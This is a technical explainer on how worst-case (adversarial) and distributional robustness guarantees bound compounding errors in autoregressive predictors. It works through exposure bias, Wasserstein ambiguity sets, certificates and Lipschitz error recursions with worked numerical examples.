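# Worst-case and distributional robustness for sequential predictors: what each guarantees about compounding errors

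## Sequential prediction and the ways an error reaches the next step

An autoregressive predictor predicts the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. A language model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A learned dynamics model predicts the state of a physical system, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. A policy learned by imitation predicts actions, each taken in a situation that earlier actions helped create. To produce a long output, the predictor adds each prediction to its input for the next one. This process is called a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, $H$.

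In a rollout, a predictor's outputs become part of its later inputs, so a wrong prediction at step 3 may make the prediction at step 4 worse. The one-step error is the error of a single prediction made from a correct history. Compounding error is the growth of the rollout's error beyond the one-step error because earlier errors alter later inputs. Researchers offer two kinds of guarantee against it. A worst-case guarantee bounds the loss for every input or perturbation in a stated set, while a distributional guarantee bounds the expected loss under one distribution or under each distribution in a stated set. How useful either guarantee is over a long horizon depends on which inputs it covers and how the error is measured.

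### Training on true histories, running on predicted ones

Write $x$ for the context (a prompt, or a starting state) and $a_1, \dots, a_H$ for the elements that follow. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_H \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} P(a_h \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{h-1}).$$

The autoregressive factorisation writes the probability of a sequence as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a model gives "good" probability 0.2 as the first word, and "morning" probability 0.5 after "good", then it gives "good morning" probability 0.1. The factorisation is exact, so for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. If the predictor is perfect, feeding its outputs back in does no harm.

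Real predictors are trained on data, usually with the logarithmic loss, which is the starting point for Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the element that came next, and training minimises the sum over all steps. The input at each step is the recorded history, whatever the model would have predicted itself, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the recorded sentence begins "the cat sat" and the model puts most of its probability on "dog" as the second word. In training, the input for the third word is still "the cat". In a rollout there is no recording, so the model may emit "dog" and must then continue from "the dog". Imitation learning has the same structure. Its standard method is behaviour cloning, the supervised prediction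 of an expert's recorded choices, and Rohatgi and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish the two modes because they fail differently. Errors can compound when a good one-step predictor is rolled out, but teacher forcing can also fail to produce a good one-step predictor in the first place. They test this on a graph where several paths leave a central node and only one reaches the goal. Teacher forcing reveals the earlier part of the correct path, so the model can fit almost every later node by following the single edge out of the previous one. It learns little about the only hard choice, which is the first step away from the centre. Both architectures they tried, the Transformer and Mamba, failed on new problems drawn from the training distribution. Bounds on compounding error usually assume a small one-step error,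 so they don't help when the model's one-step error is already large.

### Three sources of unfamiliar inputs

An attacker may alter the input, for instance by planting a sentence in a document or adding faint noise to a camera image. Attackers look for the change that does the most damage, so good average performance is weak evidence of safety against them.

The world may also have changed since the training data was collected, or the data may be incomplete. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article on learned simulators of the physical world, stresses that physical systems keep changing and that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training set. No adversary chooses this kind of shift, and it usually doesn't depend on the predictor's outputs.

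Finally, the predictor's own errors produce unfamiliar inputs. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "exposure bias" for the underlying mismatch, in which the model is trained only on real data but its inputs in use include its own predictions. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies the term in the same sense to systems that search for documents in several rounds, where a wrong passage stays in the query for every later round. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) usefully separates the mismatch from its consequences, reserving "error propagation" for the mistakes that then accumulate. Teacher forcing always creates the mismatch, but how much harm follows has to be measured.

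Exposure bias is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, that the predictor itself causes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) formalises this by writing $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits. Behaviour cloning trains on states from $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution for the expert $\pi^*$, but the learned policy $\pi$ will meet states from $d_\pi$, which changes whenever $\pi$ does. Ordinary learning theory assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, so its guarantees do not apply here. For example, an expert driver who stays in the middle of the lane never demonstrates how to get back from the verge, which the learner needs to know only because of its own steering errors.

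The sources of error can also combine. An attacker who changes one input at the start may cause a wrong prediction, which then leads to more errors through exposure bias.

To measure how far rollouts stray from observed data, Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, trained a linear classifier to tell observed inputs from inputs that a forecasting model had generated for itself. The classifier's accuracy generally rose with rollout depth, strongly on one of the three datasets and only weakly on weather data. They also argue that "distribution shift" is an incomplete description of the problem. In their toy system, the pair (0, 1) occurs both in the real data, where the next value is −1, and in rollouts, where the correct next value is +1. No predictor that receives only the two numbers can get both right, however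 much data it has. Tagging each number as an observation or a prediction removes the conflict.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of a closely related effect in language models. The model received a dictionary that assigned an integer to each word, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total. The experimenters inserted wrong answers into the record of its earlier turns at a rate they chose, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the error rate in the history rose, even for models of more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was clean. The Qwen3 models that write out reasoning before they answer stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Exposure bias also varies with the kind of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic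 Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that the effect is small for text, but reports a considerable drop on every quality measure when a model of audio tokens continues from its own output.

### Three ways to score a rollout

The most direct measure of compounding error is distance from the true trajectory. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) apply a one-step model repeatedly to its own output and record the squared difference between the predicted and real states at each step. This measure works well for a robot arm over a few dozen steps but poorly for text, since two good translations may share few words. It is also too harsh for chaotic systems over long horizons, because any small difference grows until even an excellent model's trajectory is unrelated to the true one.

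One can instead compare the distribution of rollouts with the distribution of real sequences. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories under the learned policy and under the expert. Work on chaotic systems often uses a coarser comparison, based on the distribution of states that the system visits over a very long run, ignoring their order. *A Framework for Machine Learning of Model Error in Dynamical Systems* (2021) scores its models both on individual trajectories and on this long-run distribution.

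The last option is success at a task: whether the program runs, whether the robot picks up the cup, or how much reward a policy collects on average. This can differ from accuracy at each step. Sinha and colleagues count a step as accurate if the model updates its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, but task accuracy requires that the model make no mistakes. A model that makes one mistake and then adds correctly therefore has high step accuracy but fails the task.

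Let $r$ be any measure of a finished sequence's quality that lies between 0 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the model's average $r$ falls below that of the true process by at most the Hellinger distance (defined below) between their distributions over whole sequences. A small distance therefore limits the shortfall on every such measure. A high average $r$ does not imply a small distance, since a model that always solves a problem by the same correct method may succeed every time and still lack the variety of the solutions in its data.

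Other inferences from one score to another are unsafe. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) concludes that a learned dynamics model can generalise well in the usual sense and still get the long-run statistics wrong. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) proposes a training method for chaotic systems that matches DySLIM on short-term prediction but falls slightly behind it on long-term statistics, probably because DySLIM trains on those statistics directly. Inferring task success from prediction quality is just as uncertain. *World-in-World* (2025) tested video-generating models by having an agent use them to make decisions, and found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success; how well the agent's actions controlled the generated video mattered more. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) states a theorem that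 training on rollouts reduces squared rollout error but leaves control success unchanged. The proof assumes that the states where planning breaks down are missing from both rollout training and teacher forcing, so the theorem does not cover training rollouts that reach those states.

### Measures of distance

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a map $f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest $L$ for which $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$ for all $x$ and $y$. The map $f(x) = 3x$ has $L = 3$, so inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.3 apart. The map $f(x) = x/2$ has $L = 1/2$, so it halves the distance between any two inputs. The constant depends on the worst pair of inputs, so a map that is flat nearly everywhere but steep in one place has a large Lipschitz constant.

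The other measures compare two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$. Let $P$ be a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. It is at most 1, and for the coins it is 0.1.

Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities. Its square is

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2,$$

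which for the coins is about 0.0101, so $D_H$ is about 0.101. Many textbooks halve the sum. Without the half, which is the convention of both Foster and Rohatgi, Hellinger distance is never smaller than total variation, and a bound on it bounds total variation too.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(p_i/q_i)$ when outcomes come from $P$. With natural logarithms it is about 0.0204 for the coins. KL is not symmetric, although it is commonly used as a distance, and exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes it to 0.0201. KL from $P$ to $Q$ is infinite if $Q$ is a two-headed coin, because $Q$ then gives probability zero to tails, which the fair coin produces half the time. In that case total variation is only 0.5 and Hellinger distance is about 0.77.

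These numbers change for whole sequences. Over 100 independent flips of each coin, KL adds up to about 2.04 and Hellinger distance rises from 0.10 to 0.89. No flip affects any other, so nothing compounds. Small gaps at every step can make whole sequences easy to tell apart even without feedback, so a bound that grows with the horizon does not by itself show that errors compound.

### Two running examples

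The first example is a single number that changes over time, such as a temperature. The true process is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, where $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. The predictor uses an approximation $\hat f$ that is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every input. In a rollout, it starts from the correct value $\hat x_0 = x_0$ and applies $\hat f$ to its own previous output, $\hat x_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat x_t)$. The score is the distance $e_t = |\hat x_t - x_t|$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error after one step is at most 0.01. The second step adds at most 0.01 of new error and carries forward the error from the first step, which $f$ multiplies by at most $L$. The carried error therefore shrinks if $L < 1$ and can grow if $L > 1$.

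The other example is a process that emits tokens and is always either on track or off track. When it is on track, the next token is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and puts it off track. When it is off track, it returns with probability $r$ at each token. If $r = 0$, the chance of emitting $H$ tokens without leaving the track is $(1 - \varepsilon)^H$. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with an error rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one error over 200 tokens is about 0.86. If $r > 0$, a process that has gone wrong may still reach the right final answer, so it can fail an exact-match test but pass a test of the final answer.

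Teacher forcing on correct sequences provides evidence about $\varepsilon$ but not about $r$, because every history in the training data is on track. Two predictors can therefore have exactly the same training loss even if one has $r = 0$ and the other has $r = 0.5$.

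## What a worst-case guarantee and a distributional guarantee each assert

Training loss is an average over the training data, so a low value doesn't establish how the predictor behaves on nearby inputs or on inputs from another source. A robustness guarantee covers some of these cases. What it guarantees depends mostly on which perturbations or distributions it covers without exception and which inputs it covers only on average. Worst-case and distributional guarantees differ in this way even for a single prediction, with no feedback.

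### Three risks

Let $(x, y)$ be an input and its correct answer, drawn from a distribution $P$, and let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the loss of the predictor $f$ on that pair. The ordinary risk is the expected loss:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a predictor that gets 2% of inputs wrong has an ordinary risk of 0.02.

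The adversarial risk allows an attacker to move each input by up to a radius $\rho$ before it reaches the predictor:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{P,\rho}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{|x' - x| \le \rho} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker can choose a different change for each input. If the predictor already gets 2% of inputs wrong, and the attacker can make it wrong on another 5% with changes of size at most $\rho$, the adversarial risk is 0.07.

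The distributionally robust risk is the expected loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), places distributionally robust optimisation between two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimises expected loss under one distribution, which it treats as known. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and minimises the loss at the worst point of a set. Its decisions can be too cautious because an extremely unlikely point counts as much as a common one. The compromise goes back to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and variance. Later work often uses all distributions within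 some distance of the observed data.

A certificate for one input proves that $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ within $\rho$ of $x$, without averaging over anything. The proof does not involve the correct answer $y$. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) therefore stress in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* that a certified prediction may be wrong, in which case the certificate proves that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Bounding adversarial risk requires counting the inputs that are both certified and correct. If 900 of 1,000 test inputs are correct and 700 are both correct and certified, the adversarial risk on those 1,000 inputs is at most 0.3.

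Adversarial risk thus takes the worst case over perturbations but the average over inputs. A value of 0.01 can mean that an attack always succeeds on 1% of inputs. That may be tolerable if the attacker cannot choose which input to attack, but not if they can.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, and the predictor fails on the first if that input is shifted up and on the second if it is shifted down. An attacker who chooses the direction separately for each input makes the predictor fail every time, so the adversarial risk is 1. A miscalibrated sensor that shifts every input in the same direction makes it fail half the time.

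Definitions also differ over what counts as an error at the moved input. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contrasts constant-in-the-ball risk, which keeps the original input's answer as the formula above does, with exact-in-the-ball risk, which uses the correct answer at the moved input. A perfect predictor has zero exact-in-the-ball risk, but its constant-in-the-ball risk can be positive because the correct answer changes inside the ball near a class boundary. The temperature example uses both comparisons. The one-step error, which $\varepsilon$ bounds, measures how far $\hat f(\hat x)$ is from $f(\hat x)$, the correct successor of the predicted state, whereas the trajectory error measures how far it is from $f(x)$, the successor of the true state.

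### Balls of distributions

Defining an ambiguity set of nearby distributions requires a distance, and total variation works poorly for small changes to continuous inputs. If every photograph becomes slightly brighter, the old and new collections may share no images, in which case the total variation between them is 1, its maximum.

Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a plan for the move: a joint distribution of pairs $(X, X')$ in which $X$ follows $P$ and $X'$ follows $Q$. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that any plan achieves,

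$$W_1(P, Q) = \inf_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|,$$

and the infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty(P, Q)$ is the smallest radius $\rho$ for which some plan moves nothing further than $\rho$. Take 100 equally likely inputs, spaced far apart. If all of them move by 0.1, both distances are 0.1. If one of them moves by 10 and the others stay where they are, $W_1$ is still 0.1 but $W_\infty$ is 10.

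For a ball in $W_\infty$, the distributionally robust risk equals the adversarial risk:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q) \le \rho} R_Q(f) = R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{P,\rho}(f).$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove this for inputs in a closed and bounded set, under a mild condition that ensures the maximum exists. Moving every input to the worst point within $\rho$ gives a distribution in the ball whose expected loss is the adversarial risk. No other distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss, because it also moves each input by at most $\rho$, and the adversarial risk already uses the worst point in that range. Under these conditions, a guarantee for every perturbation is therefore equivalent to a guarantee for every distribution in the ball.

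*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies the equality to training data that someone has tampered with. If the tampering moved no input by more than $\rho$, the adversarial risk on the tampered data is an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the original data.

A 1-Wasserstein ball of the same radius is larger, since it limits only the average movement. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) notes that robustness over such a ball is accordingly a stricter requirement than adversarial robustness. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the input, however, the damage is limited:

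$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q) \le \rho} R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + L\rho.$$

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) gives the bound, which follows almost directly from the definitions. Under any coupling, the loss at $X'$ exceeds the loss at $X$ by at most $L\,|X' - X|$, and under the best coupling the distance $|X' - X|$ averages at most $\rho$. The expected loss therefore rises by at most $L\rho$, which is 0.3 when $L = 3$ and $\rho = 0.1$.

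Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound is exact when the loss is convex and the inputs can range over the whole space. The distributions that approach the bound move a fraction $q$ of the probability by a distance $\rho/q$, with $q$ shrinking towards zero, so the worst case involves increasingly rare and extreme inputs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images cannot move arbitrarily far, and the bound may be pessimistic for them.

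The zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a class boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives a bound that works for it. If $W_1(P, Q) = \mu$, then for every radius $\rho > 0$,

$$R_Q(f) \le R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{P,\rho}(f) + \frac{\mu}{\rho}.$$

If inputs move by $\mu$ on average, at most a fraction $\mu/\rho$ of them can move further than $\rho$. The adversarial risk covers the rest. With an average movement of 0.001 and a radius of 0.1, the extra term $\mu/\rho$ is 0.01.

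All of this concerns changes to inputs. The usual method keeps the answer $y$ fixed by treating examples with different answers as infinitely far apart, which makes the distance between two sets of examples extremely sensitive to how often each answer occurs. If 10% of the training images show the digit seven and 11% of the images in use do, matching the two sets requires pairing some images that have different answers. The distance between the sets is therefore infinite, even if each image in use looks exactly like a training image.

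### A certificate for smooth losses and small radii

A definition of distributionally robust risk does not tell anyone how to compute it, because the supremum runs over infinitely many distributions. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made it tractable for some neural networks by replacing the limit on distance with a price. In their main experiments the cost of moving an input is its squared distance. For a price $\gamma$, define the surrogate loss

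$$\phi_\gamma(x, y) = \sup_{x'} \big\{ \ell(f(x'), y) - \gamma\,|x' - x|^2 \big\},$$

which is the most that an attacker can gain, net of the price. Write $W_2^2$ for the smallest average squared distance over all couplings. Then a duality theorem gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q) \le \rho} R_Q(f) = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \big\{ \gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_P\,[\phi_\gamma(x, y)] \big\}.$$

On the right there is only one unknown number, $\gamma$, and an average over the original distribution.

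For example, if the loss is $z^2$, all data are at $z = 1$, and $\rho = 0.1$, the worst distribution moves everything to 1.1, where the loss is 1.21. The other side of the equation is smallest at a penalty weight of $\gamma = 11$. At that weight the attacker also moves to 1.1, where the loss minus the penalty is $1.21 - 11 \times 0.01 = 1.10$, and adding $\gamma\rho^2 = 0.11$ gives 1.21 again. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the penalty no longer outgrows the loss, so the attacker can gain without limit by moving further away, and the surrogate is infinite.

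The method can handle only networks that make the loss smooth, which here means that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Lipschitz. When $\gamma$ is large enough, the curvature of the penalty then outweighs that of the loss, so the expression inside the supremum has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component whose output has a kink at zero, are not smooth. The authors prove that the search is NP-hard for these networks and recommend smooth components instead.

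For a bounded loss, their certificate states that, with high probability over the draw of $n$ training examples, the worst-case expected loss at radius $\rho$ is at most $\gamma\rho^2$ plus the average surrogate on the training set plus a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound holds simultaneously for all radii $\rho$ and penalties $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ makes the surrogate computable but corresponds to a small radius, and at larger radii the term $\gamma\rho^2$ makes the bound loose. A smaller $\gamma$ would tighten the bound, but the function maximized to compute the surrogate may then have many local maxima, and gradient ascent may miss the highest. The computed surrogate would then be too small, and the bound would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

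On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the chosen penalty made the problem single-peaked for 98% of the training images. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi report that every method kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits, and that theirs matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. They concede that the sampling error may be too large for security-critical uses, and their plots of the certificate leave it out. Applying the duality directly to a test set avoids this error, but the bound then covers only those test examples and perturbed versions of them.

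Even where the certificate is tight, it bounds an expected loss, so a single digit may still change class under a tiny perturbation. Yang and colleagues later relaxed the smoothness requirement by averaging the loss over random noise added to the input, which makes the loss smooth even for ReLU networks.

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) instead measures distance in the network's last internal layer, where the worst case is easier to compute. The certificate gives the worst expected loss at each distance from the training data. To apply it to a particular hospital or camera, we need to know how far the new data are from the training data in that layer. Measuring this distance exactly also requires labels from the new source, because the distance is defined so that examples can't change class.

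### Rare errors and large shifts

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and a predictor is wrong on 500 intervals, each $2 \times 10^{-9}$ wide, centred at 0.001, 0.003 and so on to 0.999. Its ordinary risk is one in a million, and a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no error. Yet every input lies within 0.001 of a failure, so the adversarial risk at that radius is 1. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states the general rule that the worst probability of landing in an error set, over a $W_\infty$ ball, equals the probability under the original distribution of that set expanded by the ball's radius in every direction.

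Depending on the ambiguity set, a distributional guarantee may be as pessimistic here as the worst-case guarantee or hardly pessimistic at all. The average distance to the nearest failure is about 0.0005, so even a 1-Wasserstein ball of that radius contains a distribution on which the predictor always fails. In a total variation ball of radius 0.01, the risk cannot exceed 0.010001, because at most 1% of the probability mass can move.

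Which of these figures matters depends on what changes the inputs. Random noise on a scale of 0.001 hits the bad intervals about as rarely as the original inputs do, whereas an attacker who can search for those intervals will hit one every time. Rollout errors are systematic, but no attacker chooses them, so they fit neither case. A predictor that always errs in the same direction may reach the same bad interval repeatedly.

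In the reverse situation, a predictor must say whether a temperature is above zero. Half its inputs are at $-0.5$ and half at $+0.5$. It answers all of them correctly, and a certificate covers each answer to a radius of 0.1. A new thermometer then reads a full degree too high, so every reading of $-0.5$ becomes $+0.5$ and the predictor is wrong on half of all cases. The certificates remain true because a shift of 1 is outside their radius. The bound $R^{\mathrm{adv}} + \mu/\rho$ gives $0 + 1/0.1 = 10$, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Twenty labelled readings from the new thermometer would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

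### The term that needs labels

When labelled data from the new source are missing but unlabelled inputs are plentiful, the best-known result is the domain-adaptation bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers, chosen from a class $\mathcal{H}$. Let $R_S$ be the zero-one risk on the source domain, where the training data come from, and $R_T$ the risk on the target domain, where the classifier will work. Then every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

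$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S, T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_S(h') + R_T(h')\big].$$

The quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S, T)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains the minimum in $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong on a target input, then either $h^*$ is wrong there too or the two disagree, so $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S, T)$. On the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

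Labelled source data suffice to estimate $R_S(h)$. Unlabelled inputs from both domains suffice to estimate $d(S, T)$, because disagreement between two classifiers does not depend on the correct answer. But $\lambda$ contains $R_T$, so estimating it requires labels from the target domain. Suppose the target has the same inputs as the source but every answer is reversed. A classifier that is perfect on the source then has $R_S(h) = 0$ and $d(S, T) = 0$, yet it is always wrong on the target. All of that error is in $\lambda$, which equals 1. In practice people assume that $\lambda$ is small because one good classifier ought to work on both domains. This is often reasonable for photographs from two cameras.

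It is less safe for a predictor that runs on its own outputs, because the same input may need one answer in recorded data and another in a rollout. The toy system of Green and colleagues is an example. The bound does not literally apply to their numerical forecasts, but the same obstacle arises there.

### What a test on held-out shifts establishes

Labels from the new source let us measure $R_T$ directly. A random sample of 10,000 labelled images is enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the distribution they came from to within about 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence. This is a distributional guarantee whose ambiguity set contains only that distribution.

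Researchers usually test on several such sets and hope that the results carry over to others. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which trains image-text models to resist adversarial attacks, uses four variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One contains renditions such as embroidery, paintings and toys, and another has 50,000 black-and-white sketches. ObjectNet has photographs of objects in odd poses and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 natural images that standard models fail to classify. Good results on all four would be evidence about these four kinds of difference from the training set, but not about others, such as fog or a dirty lens.

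Measuring how far a domain is from the training data does not replace testing on that domain. Mehra and colleagues took models trained on several image domains and evaluated them on many unseen ones, including artificially corrupted versions. Accuracy fell with distance, but at the same distance a single method's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% depending on the domain, and which of two methods did better also depended on the domain. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found a similar problem with controlled tests. Large pretrained models did well on datasets with deliberately constructed shifts but were often less effective on real-world datasets.

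One failure on a realistic shift refutes a claim of general robustness, but no number of successes establishes robustness to untested shifts. A test's difficulty can also depend on how its examples were chosen. ImageNet-A contains images that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong, and part of the set's difficulty was specific to that model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for stronger models each additional percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

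### Adversarial training and natural shifts

Adversarial training fits a model to inputs that an attack has altered to maximize its loss. In theory, it should help against natural changes that stay within the training radius, with no guarantee beyond it. To see what happens in practice, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. More accurate models also do better on shifted data, so to separate robustness from general accuracy, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on the ordinary one. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds that prediction. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model before the intervention. A useful method needs both to be positive, because a method that lowers accuracy on both sets can still have positive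 effective robustness if it lowers ordinary accuracy much more.

On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by the original procedure, effective robustness to adversarial attacks was uncorrelated with effective robustness to the natural shift ($r = -0.05$). The correlation was slightly higher for robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise ($r = 0.24$). The video tests used the worst frame among close neighbours that look alike to a person, the natural change most similar to a small perturbation. On these tests, by contrast, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was negative, at $-8.5$ and $-0.7$ points for ResNet-50 models, so ordinary training still gave higher accuracy on the shifted frames.

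One exception was an adversarially trained model with a denoising component, which reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and at best it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The models all classify images and date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are dated, but the distinction between effective and relative robustness is still useful for reading newer results.

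*Generalist++* (2025), for instance, combines several separately trained learners into one and reports better accuracy than other adversarial training methods on corrupted versions of the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The corruptions are synthetic, and in the 2020 study robustness to such corruptions predicted natural robustness only weakly. The comparison also covers only adversarial methods, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training itself contributes.

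*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result on natural shifts. The models trained on focal recordings, in which someone points a microphone at one bird, and had to identify species in passive recordings of whole soundscapes, which were made with other devices and included wind and overlapping calls. The study compared ordinary and adversarial training in two network designs, with the same data augmentation and optimiser settings. Training against attacks on the final classification improved mean average precision on the unaltered soundscapes by up to 10.5% in relative terms, and training against attacks on the network's internal representation improved it by up to 7.9%. Adversarial training also made the models more resistant to attacks. At a perturbation size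 of 0.01, one design's score for how much performance survives an attack rose from 0.74 to 0.89.

In the 2020 study's terms, this is a gain in relative robustness, which adversarially trained models had on average lacked on video frames. Heinrich and colleagues report that earlier studies disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce accuracy on clean data. Some find that it does reduce accuracy, particularly when training data are abundant, while others argue that the trade-off is not fundamental. Bird recordings may be well suited to adversarial training, because a different microphone or background noise changes the signal but not the call. Heinrich and colleagues also perturb the network's weights during training, which alone is known to help robustness generalise. Their comparison with ordinary training removes the input and weight perturbations together, so it is unclear how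 much of the 10.5% comes from robustness to altered inputs.

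## How worst-case bounds grow when predictions are fed back

For predictors of continuous quantities, such as temperatures or joint angles, a short recursion extends a bound on one prediction to a whole rollout. How useful the bound is over a long horizon depends mainly on whether a Lipschitz constant is above or below 1.

### Summing the errors

In the temperature example, the true process $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, and the predictor $\hat f$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every input. The triangle inequality splits the next error at $f(\hat x_t)$, the correct successor of the predicted state:

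$$e_{t+1} = |\hat f(\hat x_t) - f(x_t)| \le |\hat f(\hat x_t) - f(\hat x_t)| + |f(\hat x_t) - f(x_t)| \le \varepsilon + L e_t.$$

Starting from $e_0 = 0$ and summing over $H$ steps gives

$$e_H \le \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} L^k = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $H\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound takes these values:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
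|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | just under 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

For $L = 0.9$, the bound does not exceed $\varepsilon/(1 - L) = 0.1$, however long the rollout. If the starting value is also wrong, the bound gains a term $L^H e_0$. Huang (2026) derives a closed form with this term for learned dynamics models in *SJEPA*. After 100 steps, a starting error of 0.1 adds less than 0.000003 to the bound for $L = 0.9$ and 1,378 for $L = 1.1$.

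A more accurate predictor helps much less when $L$ exceeds 1. Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches 1. For $L = 1$, cutting the one-step error $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 extends the guaranteed horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. For $L = 1.1$, the same reduction only moves the point where the bound passes 1 from step 26 to step 49.

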